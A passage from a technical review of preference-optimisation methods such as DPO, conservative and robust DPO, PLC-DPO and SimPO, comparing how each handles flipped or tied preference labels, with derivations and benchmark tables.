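If headings appeared in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, the figure would be 75%. It doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, so the extra pairs in the averaging argument don't solve the problem. Drawing responses from more models, while still labelling them by model size without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most students. The gains that Geng and colleagues report are real and show that a single pair of sources can work. But Curci and colleagues tried several pairs from three model families, so their poor results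 are hard to attribute to one unlucky choice.

### Creating the gap with a prompt or a filter

Using one model for both responses removes some of these differences in habit. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask a model for a response that merits 10 out of 10 and treat it as chosen, then ask for one that merits a lower score and treat it as rejected. The lower score is 3 in the first round and rises in later rounds, so that the two responses become harder to tell apart. On average, a separate reward model rated responses higher when the requested score was higher.

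Over three rounds, a Mistral-7B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5% to 25.9%. With the lower score fixed at 3, it ended at 23.7%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, stayed at about 6.0. The starting model had already been through preference training on judged data, which Xu and colleagues found helpful, so the method as tested adds to a judge's work rather than replacing it. Prompts can also leave traces in the text. Some chosen responses began with an announcement of a 10-score answer, which would have identified them as chosen regardless of their quality, so Xu and colleagues had to filter them out.

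Xu and colleagues object to SPIN because it always treats the model's response as inferior. Self-Contrast, introduced in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024), addresses this with a filter. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt, and an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that can be compared, measures how similar each one is to the example response. In the main setting, Liu and colleagues discard the most similar three quarters, which are the most likely to be good, and pick rejected responses from the rest.

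On UltraChat, the starting model scored 5.90 on MT-Bench. One round of SPIN raised the score to 6.55. Self-Contrast raised it to 6.75 with one rejected response per prompt and to 6.88 with eight. DPO on a judged dataset of similar size reached 6.64. On six other benchmarks the methods scored nearly the same, with DPO on judged data slightly ahead. A stricter filter kept improving label accuracy, as measured by a reward model, but beyond a certain point the trained model got worse because the remaining rejected responses were often off-topic and too easy to reject. Using more rejected responses helped even without the filter, when many labels were wrong, which fits the averaging argument.

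Liu and colleagues justify the extra rejected responses with a theorem. It assumes that good responses to a prompt resemble one another while bad ones vary widely, so that most of the noise in the gradient comes from the rejected side and more samples reduce it. More samples don't correct for a poor example response. If the example is worse than everything the model writes, all eight of its pairs are reversed, and their errors can't cancel because they share a cause.

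## The view that the loss should allow for flipped labels

Averaging over many pairs still moves the policy in the right direction when some labels are flipped, but it leaves the margins too small, and the reversed pairs gain influence as the policy improves. Some researchers therefore keep the imperfect labels and change the loss. If a developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong, or can see from the policy's margins which ones look wrong, they can adjust the loss to account for them. Nearly all of this work uses labels from a human or model judge, plus extra flips that the researchers add at random to test their methods.

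### Smoothing the labels

Write L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed in a 2023 note, trusts each label only with probability 1 − ε. It mixes the loss for the pair as labelled with the loss for the same pair turned round:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

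This is label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers. The mixed loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3, so a single hard label no longer drives the margin to infinity. A reversed pair still pushes the margin in the wrong direction, but only until it reaches that size.

However, smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. In the earlier example, a flip rate of 0.3 cut the preference for response A from 0.9 to 0.66. Smoothing with ε = 0.3 cuts it again, to 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.564. The fitted margin is then 0.26, compared with 0.66 under plain DPO and 2.20 with clean labels. Conservative DPO helps keep the model from memorising individual pairs, but where the labels of similar pairs average out, it moves the margin further from its clean-label value.

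### Removing the bias

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss whose average over random flips equals the clean DPO loss. Call it L̂, and let m be the margin with the label the right way round. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, which gives a loss of L̂(m), and flipped with probability ε, which gives L̂(−m). The average has to match the clean loss at every margin, so it also has to match with −m in place of m:

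$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(m) + \varepsilon \hat L(-m) = L(m)$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L(-m) + \varepsilon \hat L(m) = L(-m)$$

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L̂(−m). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

$$\hat L(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Take ε = 0.3 and m = 1, where L(1) = 0.313 and L(−1) = 1.313. With the right label the corrected loss is (0.7 × 0.313 − 0.3 × 1.313)/0.4 = −0.437. With a flipped label it is (0.7 × 1.313 − 0.3 × 0.313)/0.4 = 2.063. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average to 0.313, the clean loss. (A negative loss does no harm, because training depends only on the slope.)

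Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, the corrected loss is just the DPO loss minus mε/(1 − 2ε). In the gradient, robust DPO therefore adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the DPO weight σ(−m), whereas conservative DPO subtracts ε. The weights at ε = 0.3 are:

| Margin as labelled | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.87 |

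Suppose again that the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2. Under plain DPO, the 30% of pairs that are reversed have about three times the total weight of the correct ones. Under robust DPO, the correct pairs have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61 and the reversed ones 0.3 × 1.63 = 0.49. This leaves a net weight of 0.12 in favour of the better response, which is exactly the weight that clean labels would give.

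Robust DPO gives every pair, including reversed ones, a larger gradient weight than DPO does. It does not identify wrong labels, and relies on most labels being correct. This is risky if the policy can memorise individual pairs. The DPO loss flattens out as the margin grows, but at ε = 0.3 the robust weight never drops below 0.75, so the loss on a reversed pair keeps falling without limit as the policy increasingly favours the worse response.

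The correction also adds noise. In the example, a flip changes the corrected loss by 2.5, compared with 1 for the plain loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance stays bounded if the policy's scores do, but they calculate the variance before dividing by 1 − 2ε. After the division, flips cause a standard deviation of 1.15 times the margin at ε = 0.3 and 2.45 times the margin at ε = 0.4.

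### What the correction costs in data

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far robust DPO falls short of the best possible policy, measured in average true reward. With n pairs and d trainable parameters, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

At ε = 0.3, this bound is 2.5 times the bound for clean labels, so the same guarantee requires 6.25 times as many pairs. The averaging argument gave the same multiple for uncorrected labels. The correction restores the margins to the right size, but it can't recover the information lost through flipped labels.

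The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, which is roughly like training only the model's last layer on fixed features. Responses from the model after supervised fine-tuning must cover the range of those features well. Each label must flip independently with the same known probability, below one half. Both responses must come from the fine-tuned model, which rules out self-play data. The bound is not very informative when d exceeds n, as it does when developers train all of a model's billions of parameters, so it mainly shows how the difficulty grows with ε.

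A correction may be unnecessary in easy cases. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse uncorrected losses, including DPO and IPO, after a limited number of training steps. They reduce a preference to a choice between two fixed tokens. The prompts form two clusters, one for each right answer, and each label flips with probability ε. They then bound the share of new prompts on which the policy orders the two tokens wrongly. With N prompts and enough separation between the clusters, this share stays close to zero as long as

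$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where γ is larger when each cluster is tighter. Setting the unknown constant to 1 gives a feel for the formula. With 10,000 prompts and γ = 1, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to about 0.41. With γ = 0.1 it doesn't hold even for clean labels.

Im and Li obtain nearly the same result for labels that are uncertain rather than flipped, where the label is almost random when two responses are close in quality. They also checked the geometry of the embeddings on Llama-3.1-8B, using Anthropic's collection of statements that express various personas. The embeddings had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the centre of their cluster, as the theory requires. This strengthens the averaging argument for random flips and short training. But the theorem concerns only whether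 the policy orders a pair correctly, and long responses of varying quality may not form two neat clusters.

### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Robust DPO applies the same flip rate ε to every pair. Dr. DPO and ROPO, both from 2024, use the policy's margins to identify pairs whose labels are doubtful.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derive Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for a range of data distributions near the observed one. Their loss is

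$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big]$$

The gradient then multiplies each pair's usual weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), up to a common factor. At β′ = 1 the weight is proportional to σ(m)σ(−m), which is the same at margins of 2 and −2, so reversed pairs no longer outweigh correct ones. A smaller β′ further reduces the weight of pairs that the policy contradicts, and a very large β′ recovers plain DPO. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising against the worst case, although the multiplier is largest for the pairs that the policy already fits best.

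ROPO, from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, goes as far as removing pairs. It alternates between training the policy and discarding a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues argue that the plain DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to discard. Suppose that 30% of labels are flipped and that 60% of raters would side with the true preference. A correctly labelled pair is then certain to have a lower loss than a flipped one only if the policy's predicted preferences are already within 4 percentage points of their final values. They therefore change the gradient weight to

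$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

For α above 1, this weight rises as the margin falls, reaches a peak and then declines. With α = 10, it is 0.39 at a margin of 2, 0.99 at 0, 0.64 at −2 and 0.35 at −5. The DPO weight rises steadily from 0.12 to 0.99 as the margin falls from 2 to −5.

The 2024 tests all used random flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped labels for IMDb film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, and found that robust DPO performed better than plain or conservative DPO at high flip rates. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on IMDb with 10%, 30% and 40% of pairs flipped. They found that flips slowed the rise in reward, and that lowering β did not compensate for this at 40%. They also report that Dr. DPO improved results with and without flips. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback and two other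 datasets, and ROPO's win rate dropped by at most 4%, even with 40% of labels flipped. The models are old now, and each group tested mainly its own method, so the comparisons from 2026 are more informative.

### Treating each pair as clean, flipped or tied

Discarding a flipped pair wastes information, because the pair is still useful if one turns it round. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, build on this point in a method that they published in August. PLC stands for posterior label correction, and for each pair it works as follows:

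1. Take the pair's current margin, subtract the running average of all margins, and divide by their running standard deviation. Call the result z.
2. Convert z into three weights that add up to 1. The "clean" weight is large when z is high and the "flip" weight when z is low, while the "tie" weight is largest when z is near zero.
3. Use these weights to mix three losses: the DPO loss, the DPO loss for the reversed pair, and a loss that is lowest when the margin is zero.
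4. Blend the mixture with the plain DPO loss. The more clearly one of the three weights dominates, the larger the mixture's share.

The first 7% of training uses plain DPO, because early margins carry little information. With the default settings, and assuming equal starting weights for the three states, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation above average gets weights of 91% clean, 6% tie and 2% flip. A pair whose margin is one standard deviation below average gets 2% clean and 91% flip. The method needs no second model and takes no measurable extra time.

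Cho and colleagues ran 57 comparisons, each a combination of a training dataset, a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a benchmark. A reward model judged each method's responses against those of plain DPO trained on the same data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Training data | Comparisons | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 50.2 |
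| HH-Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 48.5 |
| ORPO-mix | 7 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 |

A baseline called rDPO came second overall, at 55.5. The name usually stands for robust DPO, but the description of the experiments cites a paper on length bias for it, so it may be a different method.

PLC-DPO's lead comes entirely from the first two datasets. HH-Golden consists of prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, with better, newly generated responses in the chosen position. Its ordering depends largely on where the responses came from and is probably right in most pairs. It is hard to explain a 74% win rate on HH-Golden by saying that PLC-DPO repairs flipped labels. PLC-DPO may also help in another way, such as by keeping margins from growing too large.

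Cho and colleagues tested for flips directly by swapping a share of the UltraFeedback labels and training Qwen2.5-1.5B. The win rates below are on the Vicuna benchmark against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.9 | 55.6 | 51.3 |
| 10% | 65.6 | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| 20% | 71.3 | 65.0 | 43.1 |
| 30% | 61.9 | 56.9 | 33.8 |

Vicuna has only 80 prompts, and each figure comes from a single run, so chance could move it by about 11 points either way. The gap between PLC-DPO and Dr. DPO is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO mostly isn't. PLC-DPO and ROPO were also close on the other datasets with 30% of labels flipped. Compared against DPO trained on the same flipped labels and averaged over three benchmarks, they scored 72.3 and 69.3 on Nectar, and 69.5 and 68.7 on ORPO-mix.

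The tie test replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% with 30% added ties. RE-PO, which allows for flips but not ties, reached 51.6%. The result matters for source labels, where ties are probably common.

The tie state's contribution is less clear. In a model trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, the average tie weight was only slightly higher for the added ties (0.094) than for the other pairs (0.084). The flip weight differed more, averaging 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the other pairs. When Cho and colleagues removed the tie state, the average win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 59.0 to 57.6, whereas removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6. The tie weight does follow human opinion to some degree. On MultiPref, a dataset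 with several human labels per pair, it averaged 0.081 where raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most of them chose a tie.

A method that corrects labels with the policy's own margins could also confirm its own mistakes. If the policy starts out preferring the wrong response, PLC-DPO may reverse a correct label and so strengthen the error. Cho and colleagues checked for this in three ways:

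- With 20% of labels flipped, the flip weight averaged 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. A flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an untouched one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- On 8,000 pairs that they had not used for training, the flip weight predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with a score of 78% on the same scale.
- Extending the period of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training left the detection of flips unchanged and raised the win rate from 71.0 to 73.6. If early mistakes had been feeding on themselves, a later start should have improved detection.

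These results suggest that the correction doesn't keep amplifying its own errors when flips are random. They don't rule out errors that the policy and the labels share, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the reference model make the same mistakes.

### Learning a weight for each pair

PLC-DPO turns margins into weights by a fixed formula. Two other methods from 2026 learn the weights during training.

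Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from the point where the margin settles for a mixture of labels. If a share q of the labels favours response A, and labels for A have weight g⁺ while labels for B have weight g⁻, the fitted margin is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}$$

In the earlier example, a weight ratio of about 4.6 raises the margin from 0.66 back to 2.20. Nobody knows the right ratio for a real pair, so Qu and colleagues use a small neural network to set the weight from the implicit rewards of the two responses. An inner training loop trains the policy on the weighted pairs, and an outer loop adjusts the network so that the resulting policy does well on a separate set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this recovers the margins that clean data would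 give.

Clean labels are often unavailable, so the practical version does without them. It translates prompts into Chinese and back, leaves the responses unchanged, and adjusts the weights so that the policy's preference stays the same under both wordings. Qu and colleagues report improvements over several DPO variants on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, with the clearest gains at medium and high flip rates.

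The theorem doesn't cover this version. A preference that survives rewording is stable but may be wrong. For example, a policy that had learnt to favour whichever response has no bullet points would easily pass the rewording test.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, give each pair its own reliability w, the probability that the label passes on the true preference. The probability of seeing the label is then

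$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

When a pair's reliability w is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 training reverses the preference. Because each pair has its own w, training could fit any label by adjusting w instead of the policy, so the loss includes a penalty for values of w below 1. The penalty keeps w at exactly 1 whenever the policy's ranking matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. It also levels off, so w can drop to 0 for a pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit and then alternates between updating the reliabilities and updating the policy.

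Luo and colleagues scale the margins as PLC-DPO does but don't subtract the average, which is an improvement. In PLC-DPO, a pair with a below-average margin can have a negative z even when the policy ranks the two responses in the labelled order. That probably explains why, in one of the tests by Cho and colleagues, "flip" was the largest weight for 26% of pairs when only 5% of the labels had been swapped.

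They also prove a limit on any method of this kind. If the true strength d of every preference is known, in log-odds, and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible guess from a single label about whether it is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). The error rate is 27% if 73% of raters would prefer the same response and 10% if 90% would. Finding every flip among n pairs requires |d| to be about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, which means 99.995% of raters would agree.

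Their language model experiment is the best comparison of the methods so far. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds, and gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates on 2,000 prompts against DPO trained on unflipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
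|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, which fits the double shrinkage described above. Robust DPO recovered most of the lost performance at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%, even though it had the correct ε. The two methods that treat pairs individually did not get worse as the flip rate rose, and both did better than plain DPO on unflipped labels.

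Luo and colleagues then measured how much of each method's correction fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, the share was 10%, 20% and 30% at those flip rates, which is what random placement would give. For reliability-weighted DPO it was 26%, 43% and 51%. Yet the two methods had almost the same win rates, so finding the flipped pairs can't be the main reason for PLC-DPO's success. Blending each pair evenly with its reverse doesn't explain it either, because conservative DPO does that and came last. PLC-DPO's chance-level shares are also hard to reconcile with the 73% detection score that Cho and colleagues report. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since Cho and colleagues tracked the flip weight during training, whereas Luo and colleagues recalculated the full correction on the finished model.

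### Setting the flip rate without a judge

Robust DPO needs a value for ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This works if the held-out labels are clean or if someone judges the trained models, so a developer who has only the source labels can't rely on it.

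The labels alone are not enough to determine how many were flipped. An observed preference of 0.66 fits a true preference of 0.9 with 30% flips and a true preference of 0.66 with no flips equally well. Source labels give each pair only one label, so even the 0.66 can't be observed.

A wrong guess can be expensive. If the observed preference is q and the developer assumes a flip rate of ε̂, robust DPO settles where

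$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - 1/2}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

The table applies this to the same example, where q = 0.66 and the true flip rate is 0.3.

| Assumed flip rate | Preference after correction | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.33 | 0.97 | 3.50 |
| 0.34 or more | 1 or more | no finite value |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but this is much less harmful than guessing too high. A guess only four percentage points too high removes the loss's minimum, so the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, robust DPO had an estimation error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for plain DPO. The correction also rescales the average gradient without changing its direction, so it amplifies errors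 that run the same way across a topic.

A developer could estimate the flip rate by judging a small sample by hand. With 200 pairs and a flip rate near 0.3, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, and given the table, it would be wise to use the lower end of that range. This still requires a judge, but takes a tiny fraction of the work of judging the whole dataset.

The later methods partly avoid the need to know the flip rate. Wu and colleagues object that estimating the noise takes considerable resources and may miss its more complex forms, and their Dr. DPO uses a setting called β′ instead of a flip rate. ROPO needs the share of pairs to discard, and reliability-weighted DPO needs the degree of disagreement at which a pair starts to lose weight. The right values for these settings also depend on how noisy the labels are, but they seem easier to find. Cho and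 colleagues used one configuration of PLC-DPO for all 57 comparisons. When they varied its settings one at a time, all 24 variants beat DPO, with win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. Luo and colleagues chose their threshold in a single run with 20% of labels flipped and kept it for every other flip rate.

### When the policy disagrees with a correct label

Dr. DPO, ROPO, PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO all treat a low margin as a sign that the label may be wrong. But a low margin may also mean that the label is right and the policy hasn't yet learned to prefer the better response. Suppose the chosen response solves a difficult mathematics problem and the rejected one makes a fluent mistake that the policy favours. Plain DPO gives this pair a large weight, so the policy can learn from it. A method that relies on the policy's margin reduces the weight or reverses the pair. With source labels,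 this could seriously limit what the policy learns, because the better source's advantage may lie in exactly what the policy can't yet do.

ROPO shows the danger most clearly. On Nectar, whose labels Cho and colleagues consider comparatively clean, it won only 34.6% of comparisons with plain DPO, but it was among the best methods when 30% of the labels were flipped. This is probably because ROPO discards a fixed share of pairs whether or not their labels are wrong, so it loses good examples when the data is clean. Liang and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and sample new responses to make up for the prompts that filtering removes, but that was evidently not enough on this dataset.

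Reliability-weighted DPO is more selective but still makes many mistakes. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones. With 10% of the 19,852 labels flipped, that is roughly 600 flipped pairs and 2,000 correct ones, so most of the pairs that lost weight had the right label. Luo and colleagues reply that their settings for language models only reduce the weight of a suspect pair and rarely reverse it, so wrongly suspecting a correct pair does little harm. Their win rates support this, at least for general instruction-following.

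Cho and colleagues give a similar answer. PLC-DPO discards nothing, and it falls back on the plain DPO loss where the evidence is unclear. But the flip weight was a poor guide in another of their tests, where they flipped labels on hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, it averaged 0.074 on the flipped pairs and 0.275 on the others, so the method treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the untouched ones. A flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one only 29% of the time, rising to 49% with 20% flips and 59% with 30%. They describe this measure as a rough diagnostic, since some of the untouched labels may also be wrong. Even so, the 49% is far below the 73% they found in the other test with 20% flips.

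Both groups also start by training the policy with plain DPO. Luo and colleagues found that the margins of a briefly trained policy identify flips poorly, and that a second epoch raised the share of true flips among the suspect pairs from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate. Their guarantee that the method finds clear flips requires the initial DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction. Random flips at a rate below one half usually preserve that direction, but flips that depend on the content of the responses can change it, and the later steps then stay close to the wrong starting point.

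## The view that the loss should reflect how far apart the responses are

While corrections for flipped labels deal with whether the chosen response is better, other researchers start from how much better it is. A DPO label records a large improvement and a near tie in the same way, so both pairs get equal weight at the start of training. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) object that some preferences are slight and others strong, as when one of the two responses is toxic. They want the loss to require a larger gap between the responses when the preference is stronger.

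Methods of this kind subtract a target margin γ from the score gap. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss and its gradient weight are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s^+ - s^- - \gamma), \qquad \text{weight} = \sigma\big(\gamma - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

With implicit rewards as scores and γ = 0, this is DPO. A positive target raises the weight of every pair:

| Score gap as labelled | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
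|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

When the gap equals the target γ, the pair's weight is still 0.5, and with a single hard label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past γ. A larger target mainly keeps the pair influential for longer.

### One target for every pair

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the same target for all pairs and also change the score. They replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

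$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The formula uses no reference model, which saves memory. Dividing by length matters because a long response nearly always has a lower total log-probability than a short one. When Meng and colleagues left out this division, the model drifted towards long, poor responses.

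They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the target gap in average log-probability is 0.5, so a typical token of the chosen response should be about 1.65 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. As they raised γ, quality improved and then declined.

SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical prompts. With Mistral-7B after SFT, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5% for SimPO and 15.1% for DPO. These gains come from the new score and the target together, so they don't measure what the target contributes. The labels were also good. In half the experiments, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and paired the one a ranking model scored highest with the one it scored lowest, which makes near ties and reversals less likely.

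A fixed target margin, γ, cannot correct a pair labelled in the wrong order. When the gap is zero, setting γ = 1 raises the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.73, whether the label is correct or reversed. If 30% of labels are reversed, the net weight towards better responses rises from 0.20 to 0.29, but a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

The target has a larger effect later in training. If the labels of similar pairs average out, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.85 when 30% of labels are flipped, and γ = 1 raises this to 1.43. This undoes some of the shrinkage that flips cause, without an estimate of the flip rate. But the target widens the margin in whichever direction the labels favour. In the earlier example of creative prompts, where only 25% of labels are right, the margin for the better response settles at −1.10 under plain DPO and at −1.78 with γ = 1.

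SimPO may also treat self-play data differently from the start. It has no reference model, so the score gap is not zero before training. The model generated the rejected response and probably assigns it a higher probability per token than the example response. Most pairs would then begin with a negative gap and a weight well above one half, whether or not the example response is good.

### A target taken from scores

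Amini and colleagues keep DPO's implicit rewards and give each pair its own target, which they call an offset:

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y^+) - \text{score}(y^-)\big)$$

The function f is increasing, and α sets the strength of the effect. Setting α = 0 gives DPO. The scores come from outside the policy, from a classifier, a test of whether code runs, or human ratings.

They also give the offset a probabilistic meaning. Suppose each response's apparent quality is its implicit reward plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The chance that the chosen response has the higher apparent quality is then exactly σ(m), as in Bradley–Terry, and the chance that it leads by more than Δ is σ(m − Δ). Adding an offset of Δ to DPO therefore changes the objective from maximising the likelihood that the chosen response leads to maximising the likelihood that it leads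 by more than Δ.

In their test on film reviews, a sentiment classifier scored each review from 0 for surely negative to 2 for surely positive. If the chosen review scores 1.95, the gap is 1.85 against a rejected review at 0.10 and 0.35 against one at 1.60. With the offset equal to the gap, the two pairs have starting weights of 0.86 and 0.59, so the clear pair initially counts about one and a half times as much as the close one.

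Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-large this way on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. For each dataset they plotted the reward of many trained models against their KL divergence from the starting model, and looked at the models that no other model beat on both measures. The share of these that used an offset was 100%, 66% and 100%, respectively. In an experiment on avoiding toxic text, the shares were 100%, 100% and 57% for 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 pairs. For summaries, where the offsets came from human ratings, the offset raised the average win rate against human-written summaries. The models are small and old, but the finding that offsets help most when pairs are scarce is plausible, since a score gap carries more information than a label.

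The method handles near ties less well than its motivation suggests. A pair with equal scores has an offset of zero, so it starts with the ordinary DPO weight of 0.5, and a positive offset can at most double that weight for clear pairs. Keeping ties from influencing training would require a large negative offset or a separate tie term like the one in PLC-DPO.

If someone scored a source-labelled pair and found the chosen response worse by 2, an offset of −2 would cut the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.12. The pair would still train the model towards the worse response, though less strongly. Anyone who trusts the scores enough to set the offset from them would do better to swap the labels.

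### Targets that follow the policy's own gaps

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set a separate target for each pair without outside scores. Their method, γ-PO, works with either DPO's or SimPO's scores. They observed that most training pairs had score gaps close to zero under SimPO, and they treat such pairs as ambiguous. For each batch, γ-PO does the following:

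1. It computes the policy's current score gap on every pair and adds gaps from recent batches, for a more stable picture of their distribution.
2. It divides a fixed budget of target margin among the pairs, so that the average target stays at a chosen value γ₀ and no target is negative.
3. It picks the division that makes the total loss smallest, with a penalty of strength τ for departing from equal shares.
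4. It updates the policy with these targets held fixed.

Raising a pair's target adds little to the loss in step 3 if the pair's gap is already wide, so pairs with wide gaps get higher targets and pairs with narrow or negative gaps get lower ones. Suppose step 3 lowers the target of a doubtful pair with a gap of 0 from 1 to 0.8, and raises the target of a clear pair with a gap of 2 from 1 to 1.2. The doubtful pair's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.69, and the clear pair's weight rises from 0.27 to 0.31.

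The doubtful pair still has more than twice the weight of the clear one, and more than the 0.50 it would have without a target. Dr. DPO and ROPO go much further in cutting the weight of pairs that the policy contradicts. In γ-PO, the penalty in step 3 also keeps the targets close together. Under Sun and colleagues' update rule, the highest target can be at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the lowest. Their settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10, which allow a difference of only 4%. If they list γ₀ as a fraction of β, as SimPO's public code does, its actual value is 4 and the limit is about 1.5 times.

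Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, with more smoothing where the gap is small. Their formula supports this only partly. It gives a negative amount of smoothing when the policy narrowly favours the chosen response and the target is lowered. With γ₀ = 1, a target of 0.8 and a gap of 0.5, the amount is −0.17, which makes no sense as a flip rate. When the target is lowered, the amount is positive only if the policy favours the rejected response.

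The results on clean data are nevertheless good. Sun and colleagues built their pairs from the best and worst of five responses, as scored by a reward model. Averaged over two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one from Arena-Hard, adding γ-PO to SimPO raised Llama-3-8B from 44.1 to 47.1, Gemma-2-9B from 63.6 to 66.6 and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.2 to 46.0. For Mistral-7B they also flipped labels at random:

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO with label smoothing | SimPO with γ-PO |
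|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 |
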